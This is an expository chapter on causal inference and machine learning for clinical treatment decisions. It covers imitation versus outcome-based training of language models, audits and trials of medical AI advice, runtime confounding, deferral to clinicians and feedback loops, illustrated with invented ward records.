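A training method's name does not show which signal it uses. Reinforcement learning, for example, can reward a model for agreeing with clinicians. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) trains a model to gather information about a patient and then recommend a first treatment. The rewards come from decisions in real clinical records, so the model still learns to imitate clinicians. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model for matching the American College of Radiology's labels for when a scan is appropriate. What that model learns is no better than the guideline behind the labels, though it may be better than learning clinicians' habits.

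*Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) combines a reward for choosing liver cancer treatment consistent with guidelines with a reward for predicting survival. The second reward uses outcomes, but predicting survival is a different task from improving it. In the invented records without severity, the most accurate forecast for a treated patient is a 62.5% chance of survival, although 72.5% of patients would survive if everyone were treated.

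Training for approval can also move a model further from the best treatment than imitation would. Suppose that clinicians mistakenly treat 60% of mild patients, as in an earlier example, and that raters share their views: 60% approve of an answer that recommends treatment and 40% approve of one that advises against it. A clone would recommend treatment to 60% of mild patients, and 87% would survive. If developers instead maximise approval, with a Kullback–Leibler penalty of λ = 0.1 for departing from the clone, the odds of recommending treatment become:

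(0.6 / 0.4) × exp((0.6 − 0.4) / 0.1) = 11.1

The model then recommends treatment for 92% of mild patients, and survival falls to 85.4%. If the reward were survival and λ stayed the same, it would recommend treatment for 48% of them, and survival would be 87.6%.

### The chat problem and the treatment problem

Weisenthal calls the task that chatbots learn the "chat problem" and argues that solving it does not solve the treatment problem. The chatbot's objective has the same form as the combined objective for treatment:

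max over π of { E_π[S(answer, question)] − λ · d(π, π̂) }

Here S is the user's satisfaction, and π̂ is a model that imitates human text. In the chat problem, the model chooses text in response to a question, and the outcome is how much the user likes it, rather than what happens to the patient as in the treatment problem. If raters of answers about statins mostly favoured diet and exercise, the chatbot would tend to recommend those, but the raters' preferences would not change how well statins work.

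As a result, a chatbot's recommendation may depend on who asks. Weisenthal cites a study in which a model gave different medical recommendations to clinicians and insurance agents. The best treatment for a given patient with given preferences is the same whoever asks.

Chatbots became good at conversation partly because their developers can try different answers on users, see which ones people prefer and retrain the model. This amounts to running randomised trials of answers, and a bad answer about a film does little harm. Doing the same for statins would mean assigning the drug at random and following patients for years, and Weisenthal regards the main barrier as ethical, not technical.

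Weisenthal warns about training a model on medical notes by giving it the part of each note that describes the patient and having it write the plan that follows. The model would learn to use medical vocabulary fluently, and if the notes discussed evidence, its plans would too. Weisenthal calls this appearance "a facade" because the training would not include what happened to the patients or how they felt about it. Fluency could also make the problem harder to notice. Weisenthal argues that patients are rightly sceptical of a risk calculator but less so of something called artificial intelligence, although both have similar statistical weaknesses.

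Developers could add outcomes by reading later notes, for example to see whether a patient on statins had a heart attack in the next ten years. The model would then learn from outcomes rather than imitate notes, under the usual assumptions of outcome-based learning. Notes may help with hidden confounders, since they should in principle explain the decisions they record, though some do so more fully than others. But notes also make positivity harder to satisfy, because no two written histories are alike.

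Chatbots have the wrong objective for choosing treatments, but that doesn't mean their advice is bad. Weisenthal compares asking a chatbot about treatment to asking it to guess the average blood pressure of the people in a room. Measuring everyone would be better, but the chatbot's guess might still be more accurate than a person's. A clinician who does a formal calculation with the wrong probability of side effects may also do worse than one who follows a rule of thumb.

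### Medical text contains more than prescribing habits

Medical text includes the results of trials, which is the best reply to Weisenthal's warning. A clone trained only on prescriptions would learn that doctors reserve digoxin for sicker patients. A language model trained on medical journals may also have learned that mortality in the DIG trial was almost the same with digoxin and placebo. Because the trial was randomised, the model can use that result without estimating anything from confounded records.

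Text can also supply evidence that local records lack. If clinicians on the invented ward treated every severe patient, no analysis of their records could show how such patients fare without treatment, but a published trial from another hospital could. A model that combined that trial's results with those of a trial in mild patients could recommend treating only severe patients, even if no clinician on the ward had ever followed that policy.

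Weisenthal agrees that a chatbot can search the literature, find a guideline and apply its threshold for statins to a patient's risk score, much as many clinicians do. But next-word prediction does not reward a model for giving a trial more weight than an online discussion. Weisenthal expects that if most of the text about statins concerned side effects, the model's answers would emphasise them. A guideline can also be wrong for an individual, because a single risk threshold does not depend on how much that person minds muscle pain.

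The reply is weakest where nobody has run a trial. For the patient with heart failure and a new kidney injury, the literature on diuretics offers physiological arguments, observational studies and expert opinion. A language model can summarise these, which may be useful, but it cannot extract a comparison that none of them contains.

### When a model takes its own answer as evidence

Language models have a further problem because each word they write depends on all the text before it, including their own words. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices, without being told where the prize was, learns that whichever box is opened contains the prize.

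This is correct as a prediction about the expert. But when the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true chance is one half. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize only because the expert knew where it was, and the model doesn't have that knowledge.

The same thing happens in the invented records if severity is missing. Clinicians gave 90% of their treatments to severe patients, so the word "treat" in a record is a strong sign of severe illness. Suppose a model writes "treat" for a patient picked at random and then predicts survival:

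P(severe | treat) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

P(survival | treat) = 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 85% = 62.5%

But the model's answer did not make the patient any more likely to be severely ill. The right calculation treats the answer as an intervention and leaves the probability of severe illness at one half:

P(survival | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 85% = 72.5%

If the model writes "do not treat" instead, it predicts 85% survival when the true figure is 65%. A user who asked for a forecast under each option would conclude that treatment is harmful.

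For a single decision, these are the same wrong numbers that an outcome learner gets from confounded records. Ortega and colleagues distinguish the two problems, which differ once there is a second decision. Suppose severity doesn't change overnight, and clinicians decide afresh each day at the same rates. If a clone wrote "treat" on Monday, effectively at random, its implied chance that the patient is severely ill rises to 90%. With no new information, it recommends treatment on Tuesday with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, when it should still be 50%. After two such recommendations, the implied chance of severe illness is 99%. This error doesn't depend on outcome data, because it comes from using the clone's own recommendations as evidence about the patient.

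Ortega and colleagues simulated this with five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert usually played the best machine. An imitator that counted its own past choices as evidence ended up mostly playing a wrong machine in two of three sample runs. An imitator that learned only from the payouts ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three of its runs.

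More records do not help, because the model already predicts the recorded expert correctly. Ortega and colleagues instead propose letting the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what they would have done at each point. Stored records cannot provide this, because once the model chooses a different treatment, the rest of the record still describes what happened after the recorded one.

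How much this matters in practice depends on what else the prompt contains. If the prompt states that the patient is severely ill, the word "treat" adds no information, and both calculations above give 60%. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small whenever the other information reveals the hidden factor. Later training on a model's own answers might also reduce the effect, but only if the scores reflect the patient's true condition and not just how well the answer reads.

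### Forecasting from health records

The problem arises most directly in models trained to continue a patient's health record. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one on the intensive-care records of 127,332 patients in Massachusetts. The model reads a record as a sequence of measurements, orders and other events, and predicts the next one. To forecast a patient's course, it generates 50 possible futures and counts how often an event such as ventilation occurs.

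TWICE's forecasts are good. Lyu and colleagues compared the model with 144 versions of conventional models trained specifically for 19 prediction tasks. They measured the chance that a patient who goes on to have an event gets a higher predicted risk than one who does not. TWICE averaged 0.836 and the best conventional model 0.834. TWICE also predicted clinicians' decisions well, scoring 0.935 for whether they would order a vasopressor within an hour of low blood pressure.

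Lyu and colleagues estimate a drug's effect by writing an order for it into the patient's record and having the model generate futures from there. They compare these with futures in which the model is not allowed to order any of the drugs under study. This is a form of g-computation, so it gives a causal answer only if the record contains the reasons for the order. Otherwise, a vasopressor order may be a sign that the patient's blood pressure is low and not recovering, and the model may predict lower pressure after the drug.

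Their tests for this had mixed results. The model correctly predicted all four side effects chosen in advance, and pantoprazole, a drug expected to make no difference, barely changed its forecasts. But for the measurements that clinicians were trying to correct, a drug with the opposite effect moved the forecasts in the same direction as the right drug. A model that treats an order as a sign of illness would produce this result. Side effects are easier to learn because clinicians rarely prescribe a drug for its side effects, so the order is weaker evidence about the patient's risk of them.

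The model therefore predicts well what will happen to patients under usual care, but it cannot be relied on to choose between treatments. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review of models that simulate patients, makes the same distinction and warns that differences between simulated treatments may come from how clinicians chose which patients received each treatment. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) changes a few characteristics of patients with COVID-19 but does not simulate alternative treatments, explaining that this would require robust causal modelling.

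### Why treatment advice is harder to grade than diagnosis

Examiners can often check a diagnosis against a test result, such as a biopsy that shows whether a patient has cancer. A single patient's record can't show which treatment is best, because it doesn't include how that patient would have done under the alternatives.

The right decision may also depend on facts outside medicine. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) gives the example of a two-centimetre nodule found by chance in the lung of a hospital patient. The nodule may well be cancer, but knowing that isn't enough to decide what to do next. Immediate biopsy may be right for someone unlikely to return, a later biopsy for someone with reliable follow-up, and repeated scans for someone with a short life expectancy.

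Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 92 American physicians to answer questions about five cases with or without GPT-4, a model from 2023. Experts had agreed on a scoring rubric for each case. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it averaged 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

The random assignment makes this good evidence that GPT-4 raised the scores. It is less clear what the scores mean for patients, because the rubric gave credit for appropriate answers but took nothing off for wrong ones, so a physician could gain points by listing several options if one was right. Longer answers tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the difference between the groups to 3.7 points. In a separate review, the share of answers judged likely to cause harm was similar in the two groups. The cases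 came from real patients, but no patient received the care that the physicians described.

### Audits of what models recommend

An audit can describe a model's recommendations without grading them as correct or incorrect. Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, gave seven models a survey that 137 physicians had answered in 2017. Respondents said which preventive services, such as cancer screening or advice on diet, they would discuss with two patients in a long or a short visit. The models ranked the services much as the physicians had, with an average correlation of 0.83.

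When physicians were divided, the models often chose the majority's answer more often than the physicians did. In the short visits, 38% of physicians said they would probably discuss lifestyle services such as diet and exercise, compared with 8.8% of the models' simulated physicians. An earlier analysis estimated that such services add many years of life, and national guidelines recommended every service on the list. The simulated physicians omitted lifestyle advice more often than real ones even though the models' training text included guidelines.

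The audit probably overstates how much the models imitate physicians by default, because its prompts asked them to act as physicians of a given age, sex and type of practice. Models that generate a chain of reasoning before answering agreed with physicians more closely than the others.

Avnat and colleagues also scored the choices by estimated years of life gained, which is closer to benefit. Several models gained more years per chosen service than the physicians, but this measure favours short lists. If three services would add 2, 1.5 and 1 years, choosing only the first gives an average of 2 years, while choosing all three lowers the average to 1.5 but raises the total to 4.5. The models with the highest averages tended to choose fewer services. Choosing fewer is sensible in a five-minute conversation, but a higher average doesn't show that patients would gain more overall.

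In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) audited mental health advice from 41 models, including recent ones. They wrote each of 19 cases in three versions, with a clinician describing a patient, a relative describing a loved one, or a person describing themselves. They collected 35,055 answers but did not use an answer key because experts disagree about many of the treatments.

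The models' advice varied greatly depending on who was asking. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug approved in the United States for binge-eating disorder. When the question was what the model would recommend, 92% of answers to clinicians included the drug, compared with 36% of answers to relatives and 18% of answers to patients. When the question was specifically about medication, the figures were 91%, 83% and 79%. The models could evidently produce this information, but often left it out of answers to patients and relatives unless they asked about medication.

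This fits Weisenthal's prediction but is not a pure test of it. Only the clinician's version named the diagnosis, so the model had somewhat different information. A clinician can also prescribe the drug, while a patient has to see someone who can.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. Deep brain stimulation, which involves surgery to implant electrodes, appeared in 95% of answers when users asked about procedures for obsessive-compulsive disorder, but in only 13% of answers to the open question. The models rated it a poor first choice, and nearly all the answers that mentioned it limited it to patients whom other treatments had failed. A count of recommendations alone would therefore make the advice look worse than it was.

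### From guidelines to outcomes in Kenya

Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model in routine care more thoroughly than almost anyone else. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and often no senior colleague to consult. A system called AI Consult reads the officer's notes as they are written and comments on the diagnosis and treatment. The officer decides whether to act on the comments.

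In a *Nature Health* evaluation, Agweyu and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from 2024. The system's advice on managing patients agreed with local guidelines in 1,455 cases (99%), but the reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases (7.8%). Only 14 cases fell short of the guidelines, so checking guideline agreement alone would have missed at least 101 of the 115 cases with harmful recommendations.

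Of the harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the officers' final notes. In 118 cases, the system fully removed a risk in the officer's first version. These numbers cannot be compared directly because they do not show how serious each risk was or whether any patient was harmed.

A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a newer version of AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the system and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

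After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the system, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. If failure was more common in some clinics than in others, the crude rates mix that difference with the effect of the system, as happened with severity in the invented records.

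The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Five fewer would be worthwhile for a system that cost about four US cents per patient in model fees, but the trial does not confirm any benefit. There was no sign that the system caused serious harm, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Expert ratings of the notes gave a much clearer result, which a developer who measured nothing else could have reported as a definite success. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that reviewers would rate the treatment plan as appropriate were 71% higher with AI Consult (95% interval 25% to 134%).

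Better-rated plans may not have produced a clear difference in outcomes for several reasons. About 98% of patients did well without the system, which left little room for improvement in two weeks. Notes may also have improved more than care did, since officers with and without the system prescribed antibiotics for fever at similar rates. Officers also did not always take the advice. Experts rated 92% of 1,000 of the system's most serious alerts as safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in another 57%.

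GPT-4o is much less capable than current models, so a newer model might do better, but showing that would require a larger trial. According to simulations the researchers cite, detecting a modest difference in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions could require more than 100,000 patients.

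## How should a model advise a clinician who can see more than it does?

Suppose research nurses scored the severity of every patient in the invented records, but the scoring stopped when the study ended. Developers can train an advisory model on the full table, but the model will not have severity scores for new patients, so it has to recommend the same treatment for everyone. Its best policy is to treat all patients, which gives 72.5% survival. The clinicians it advises still judge severity at the bedside, and 73.75% of their patients survive. If they always followed the model, 25 more patients in every 2,000 would die.

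The model correctly estimates that treatment raises average survival by 7.5 points, and a large randomised trial would confirm this. But Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) point out in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* that clinicians can do better than the best rule from even a perfect trial if they have relevant information the trial did not record. A correct average effect is therefore not enough reason to override a clinician's decision about a particular patient.

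### Confounders that are missing only in use

In runtime confounding, the training records contain a confounder that the model will not have when it is used. *Counterfactual predictions under runtime confounding* (Coston, 2021) gives feasibility and ethics as reasons a model may lack the confounder. For example, to prevent discrimination, a hospital may bar a model from using patients' income, even though income influenced past treatment.

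Developers commonly delete such variables from the training data, so that training matches use. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, explain why this is a mistake. They weight each patient's outcome by:

w = Π_t π(a_t | h_t^X) / π_b(a_t | h_t)

Here h_t is the full history and h_t^X is the part that the model will have when it is used. The new policy, in the numerator, can depend only on h_t^X. The clinicians' probabilities, in the denominator, must depend on h_t, because the clinicians used the full history to make their decisions.

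With the full record, the estimate for treating everyone weights treated severe patients by 1/0.9 and treated mild patients by 1/0.1, which gives the correct 72.5%. If developers delete severity before calculating the weights, every treated patient has a weight of 2 and the estimate is 62.5%, so the model makes the earlier mistake of recommending treatment for no one.

Even with correct weights, there is a loss that more data cannot remove. Kim and colleagues define it as the value of the best policy with the full record minus the value of the best policy without the missing variables, which is 75 − 72.5 = 2.5 points here. Because the old records contain those variables, developers can estimate the loss by learning both policies on half of the patients and comparing them on the other half. To decide which missing variables to ask for, they can repeat this for each one and subtract the cost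 of collecting it from the estimated loss.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of Alzheimer's disease with eight treatment options. They withheld a cognitive test score, four biomarkers and the disease subtype. Deleting these variables from the training data did little harm, but knowing the subtype when the policy was used raised the policy's value by 6.05 points on the simulator's scale (95% interval 5.58 to 6.53). None of the other five variables produced a clear gain. It can therefore be worth asking the clinician about a confounder even when deleting it from the training data does no harm, because the best treatment can depend on it.

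The selection procedure was conservative. When the subtype cost nothing to collect, the procedure chose it in only 58.7% of repetitions, even with 20,000 simulated patients in each. The approach also requires the old records to contain every confounder. If nobody had scored severity, the calculation could not estimate the value of collecting it.

### Advice based on a patient's own words

A chatbot that advises patients directly has a similar problem, because it may have learned from laboratory results and doctors' assessments but receives only a typed description of symptoms. Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding*, define the quantity that such a system needs as the average effect among patients who would write the same text:

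τ(t) = E[τ(X) | T = t]

X is a patient's full record, T is the description the patient wrote, and τ(X) is the treatment effect for patients with that record. If T leaves out some of the reasons for treatment, comparing treated and untreated patients with similar descriptions does not give τ(X).

Suppose 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones mention breathlessness, making it as good a guide to severity as the nurse's note in the earlier example. The true effect of treatment is +17.5 points among patients who mention breathlessness and −2.5 points among those who don't. As with the note, the crude comparison makes treatment look harmful for patients who mention it, and a chatbot that used the crude comparisons would recommend treatment to no one. If the chatbot used the true effects instead, it would recommend treatment only to patients who mention breathlessness, and 73.75% of all patients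 would survive, the same as under the clinicians.

Ma and colleagues use a doubly robust method to estimate the treatment effects from the full records, including the recorded outcomes. They use a language model only to turn each record into the description that such a patient might write. A second model then learns to predict the estimated effects from these descriptions.

The researchers tested the method on data from a stroke trial and an intensive-care database, with partly simulated outcomes so that the true effects were known. Its error was about 40% lower than the best text-only method's on the stroke data and 35% lower on the intensive-care data. However, a language model wrote all the descriptions. If severely ill real patients were too unwell to mention their breathlessness, a model trained on these descriptions would misjudge them. Developers would need to check the method on messages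 from real patients.

### The clinician's intention as evidence

A model without data on severity can still learn something about it from whether the clinician intends to treat the patient. In the invented records, 90% of the patients whom clinicians chose to treat were severely ill, compared with 10% of the others.

In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl studied bandit problems, which are repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. They found that when hidden factors influence the choices, a decision-maker may need both experimental and observational data to do well. A randomised trial gives the correct average effect but discards the information in people's intended choices.

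The invented example shows how the two kinds of data fit together. In the ordinary records, 62.5% of the patients whom clinicians chose to treat survived. Suppose a trial in the same population finds 72.5% survival when everyone is treated. Clinicians would have treated half of these patients, so the survival rate with treatment among the other half, q, must satisfy:

72.5% = 0.5 × 62.5% + 0.5 × q

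The answer is q = 82.5%. The same calculation for patients who go untreated gives the remaining unknown value in this table.

| Clinician's intention | Survival if treated | Survival if not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 62.5% | 45% |
| Do not treat | 82.5% | 85% |

The best decision in both rows is the one the clinician intended. A model with this information would leave every decision unchanged and achieve 73.75%, even though neither dataset records severity.

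A clinician's intended decision can also be a reason to do the opposite. Suppose clinicians at another hospital misread the signs of illness and treat 10% of severe patients and 90% of mild ones, and 63.75% of their patients survive. The patients and the treatment are the same as at the first hospital, so a trial there would give the same results, 72.5% and 65%, and could not by itself distinguish the two hospitals. Combining the trial with the second hospital's records would show that reversing every intended decision raises survival to 73.75%.

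*Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet, 2024) calls rules that also use the clinician's intended treatment "superoptimal". The best such rule does at least as well as both the clinicians and the best conventional rule, since it could always follow the intention or always ignore it. With no hidden confounders, it is identical to the best conventional rule. Stensrud and colleagues also show that, with two treatment options, estimating the value of the best superoptimal rule from non-experimental data needs no stronger assumptions than doing so for a conventional rule. With three or more options, the equation above has more than one unknown.

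Using clinicians' intentions is harder over a long series of decisions. Laurendeau and colleagues note that clinicians have little reason to think about or report what they would do if an algorithm makes the decision anyway, and that their answers may become less reliable after it has repeatedly contradicted them. They propose following the clinician until switching to an algorithm would be better for the patient, and then letting the algorithm make the remaining decisions. When to switch depends on the patient's history and the clinician's choices so far. The best rule of this kind is at least as good as either the clinicians or the algorithm alone, because it can switch immediately or never.

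One illustration of the method uses a trial of 630 people with chronic back pain, who were randomly assigned one treatment at the start and another three months later. The trial did not record what the patients' physicians would have recommended, so the analysis assumes additional records of ordinary care for 1,000 hypothetical patients. The example therefore explains the method but is not evidence that it improves care for back pain.

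### When to recommend and when to defer

Many hospitals have neither a relevant trial nor a record of severity. At these hospitals, an advisory model can recommend treatment for some patients and defer to the clinician for the rest. *B-Learner* (2023) tests a simple rule, which is to recommend a treatment only if the range of effects possible under a stated amount of hidden confounding excludes zero.

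Suppose developers use the invented records without severity and set Γ, the limit on how far a hidden factor can shift the odds of treatment, to 2. Sharp bounds then put survival between 46.9% and 71.9% if everyone is treated and between 77.5% and 88.8% if no one is. The ranges do not overlap, so the simple rule recommends withholding treatment from everyone, and actual survival falls from 73.75% to 65%. With Γ above 2.5, the ranges overlap, so the model defers every decision and survival stays at 73.75%.

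In *When to Act and When to Ask* (2024), Ghoummaid and Shalit also consider how well the clinicians' own decisions turned out. Their method assigns each option a penalty and trains a model to choose the option with the lowest penalty.

| Option | How the cost is calculated | Cost at Γ = 2, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend treatment | Highest possible survival without treatment minus lowest with it | 41.9 |
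| Recommend no treatment | Highest possible survival with treatment minus lowest without it | −5.6 |
| Defer | Lowest possible survival under the option the clinician rejected minus the recorded outcome | −11.6 |

The last figure is an average over all patients. The method correctly defers here, at a value of Γ for which the simple rule gives the wrong decision.

However, the penalty for deferring depends on how much the developer trusts the clinicians' choices. Ghoummaid and Shalit also offer a version that uses the highest possible survival under the rejected option. The penalty is then +6.6 points, and the model recommends no treatment.

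We cannot tell from the records which version is better, because they fit equally well the world described earlier, in which all patients are alike and treatment harms them. In that world, deferring to the clinician would keep survival at 73.75%, when withholding treatment would raise it to 85%.

Ghoummaid and Shalit prove that their method chooses at least as well as both the clinician and the simple rule for any patient whose two potential outcomes lie within the estimated ranges. This guarantee is of little use for survival, because a patient either lives or dies. The outcome is 100% or 0%, and a range such as 46.9% to 71.9% contains neither.

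In their tests on artificial data, the method did better than the simulated expert at every assumed level of confounding. Two earlier methods did so only when the assumed level was near the true one. Another test used real characteristics of premature infants and simulated outcomes. The researchers made the simulated expert perfect for the 59% of infants whose mothers had worked during pregnancy. The method performed best when it deferred about 60% of cases to the expert, which suggests that it had learned where the expert was reliable. Learning this was easier than it would often be in practice, because a recorded variable identified those cases.

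Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* that this penalty for deferring relies on single outcomes, which are partly due to chance. They instead base deferral on how much the two ranges overlap. If one treatment's outcome could be anywhere from 5 to 15 and the other's from 8 to 18, the overlap is 7 and the combined range is 13, so the target probability of deferral is 7/13, or 54%, whatever happened to the patient. Their method did better than the others in most of their simulated tests, but it ignores the evidence outcomes give about the clinicians' skill. In the invented records at Γ = 2, where the ranges do not overlap, it would recommend withholding treatment.

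Ghoummaid and Shalit acknowledge that their method assumes the same experts will keep making the same decisions after the system is installed. This assumption would no longer hold if a hospital hired new staff or its doctors began to rely on the system.

### Are clinicians' exceptions knowledge or error?

Deferral helps only if clinicians know something useful about the patients the model passes to them. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer tested this for heart attacks in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022). They trained a model to predict which emergency patients would test positive for a blocked heart artery, then examined cases where doctors' testing decisions departed from the predicted risk.

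Mullainathan and Obermeyer found evidence that the departures did not reflect superior knowledge. Tests on predictably low-risk patients seldom led to any benefit, while apparently high-risk patients whom doctors did not test went on to have heart attacks and other serious events, including deaths. Some shifts test more patients than others for reasons unrelated to who arrives, and a comparison of shifts supported the same conclusion. The doctors seemed to use too simple a picture of risk and to give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

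This is strong evidence that some departures from a model are mistakes, so developers should not assume that clinicians have a good hidden reason for every exception. But it does not show that clinicians generally lack useful information the model doesn't have. Decisions about tests are easier to check than decisions about treatment, because the test result shows whether the patient had the disease.

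A group of clinicians can have useful knowledge and still make mistakes. In the invented records, clinicians' bedside judgement of severity makes their decisions 5 points better than treating a random half of patients. Their departures from the best policy, such as leaving 100 severe patients untreated, make their decisions 1.25 points worse than that policy. A good adviser would correct those departures without discarding the clinicians' judgement of severity.

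### What to tell the clinician

If severity was in the training records, the model can report the treatment's effect at each level of severity instead of recommending one treatment for everyone. Treatment raises survival by 20 percentage points in severe illness and lowers it by 5 in mild illness. If clinicians judged severity correctly and followed this advice, 75% of patients would survive, more than if either the clinicians or the model decided alone.

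The model could also prompt the clinician to enter whether the illness is severe before it recommends anything. A question is worth asking only if the answer could change the decision. If age reduced the benefit of treatment in severe illness from 20 points to 15, the model would still recommend treatment, so asking for the patient's age would only take time. *Active Feature Acquisition for Personalised Treatment Assignment* proposes choosing which information to collect for each patient separately, since tests can be slow and expensive.

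Advice should make clear whether it describes usual practice or estimated benefit. "Clinicians treated half of the patients with records like this one" is the kind of prediction made by a model that copies clinicians. "Treatment raised average survival by 7.5 points in a trial" is an estimate of benefit, although it may not apply to a patient with mild illness. A clinician who sees only "treatment recommended: 50%" cannot tell which of these it means. Identifying the source of each claim matters even more for a language model, because its training mixes imitation with approval.

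When the records contain no comparable patients, the model should report this and make no recommendation. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) combines three reasons to defer: too few similar patients, too little overlap between treatments and possible hidden confounding. In its tests on the infant data, all three helped avoid wrong recommendations. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, the model instead finds a set of policies that all seem nearly optimal and abstains on patients for whom those policies recommend different treatments. This detects uncertainty about which policy is best, but a hidden confounder can bias every policy in the set in the same way.

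The effect of a model's advice also depends on which recommendations clinicians accept, because algorithms often assist human decision-makers rather than replace them (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024). Suppose the model in the invented hospital recommends treating everyone. Clinicians already treat 1,000 patients, so the advice can change treatment only for the 100 severe and 900 mild patients they would have left untreated.

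| Whom clinicians additionally treat | Overall survival |
|---|---|
| No one | 73.75% |
| All the severe patients | 74.75% |
| A random half of these patients | 73.1% |
| All the mild patients | 71.5% |

The same recommendation can help or harm, and its accuracy on old records does not show which will happen.

### How advice changes later records

Once clinicians start to accept a model's advice, the records used to train the next model include decisions influenced by that advice. Suppose a model trained without data on severity advises against treatment, and each new version leads clinicians to stop treating half of the patients they still treat, regardless of severity.

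| Records collected | Patients treated | Survival, treated / untreated | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 1,000 | 62.5% / 85% | 73.75% |
| Under the first version | 500 | 62.5% / 71.7% | 69.4% |
| Under the second version | 250 | 62.5% / 67.9% | 67.2% |
| Under the third version | 125 | 62.5% / 66.3% | 66.1% |

Untreated patients do better in every row, so each new version repeats the harmful advice. As the number of treated patients falls, so does the amount of evidence that could correct that advice.

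A clone can also reinforce the mistakes it copies. If clinicians mistakenly treat 60% of mild patients, a clone that follows the majority recommends treatment for all of them. If that advice leads clinicians to treat half of the mild patients they would otherwise have left untreated, the rate rises to 80%, and after another round to 90%. The clone's agreement with clinicians rises from 60% to 90%, so the model appears to improve, but survival among mild patients falls from 87% to 85.5%.

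To detect such effects, a hospital can ask clinicians which treatment they intend to give before it displays the advice, then store the intention, the advice and the final decision. Clinicians have more reason to answer carefully than they would if an algorithm decided, because they still make the final choice. The stored intentions also record clinicians' unaided judgement, although that judgement may change as they learn from the model.

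Randomising the rollout gives better evidence. Suppose the hospital displays the first version's advice for a random half of patients. Clinicians treat 25% of patients when shown the advice and 50% otherwise, and survival is 69.4% with the advice and 73.75% without it. Detecting this difference would take about 3,300 patients at the usual standards of significance and power, if the hospital randomised patients individually and the two groups did not influence each other. Detecting an improvement from 73.75% to 75% would take about 38,000, so a trial can detect serious harm much sooner than a slight benefit.

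The random display can also correct the model. Because chance alone determines who receives the advice, it serves as an instrument, like the doctors' preferences in the earlier example. If advice affects survival only by changing treatment, the effect of treatment among patients whose care the advice changed is:

(73.75% − 69.375%) / (50% − 25%) = 17.5 percentage points

The model had estimated from the old records that treatment lowers survival by 22.5 points. Among the patients who went untreated because of its advice, treatment would have raised survival by 17.5 points.
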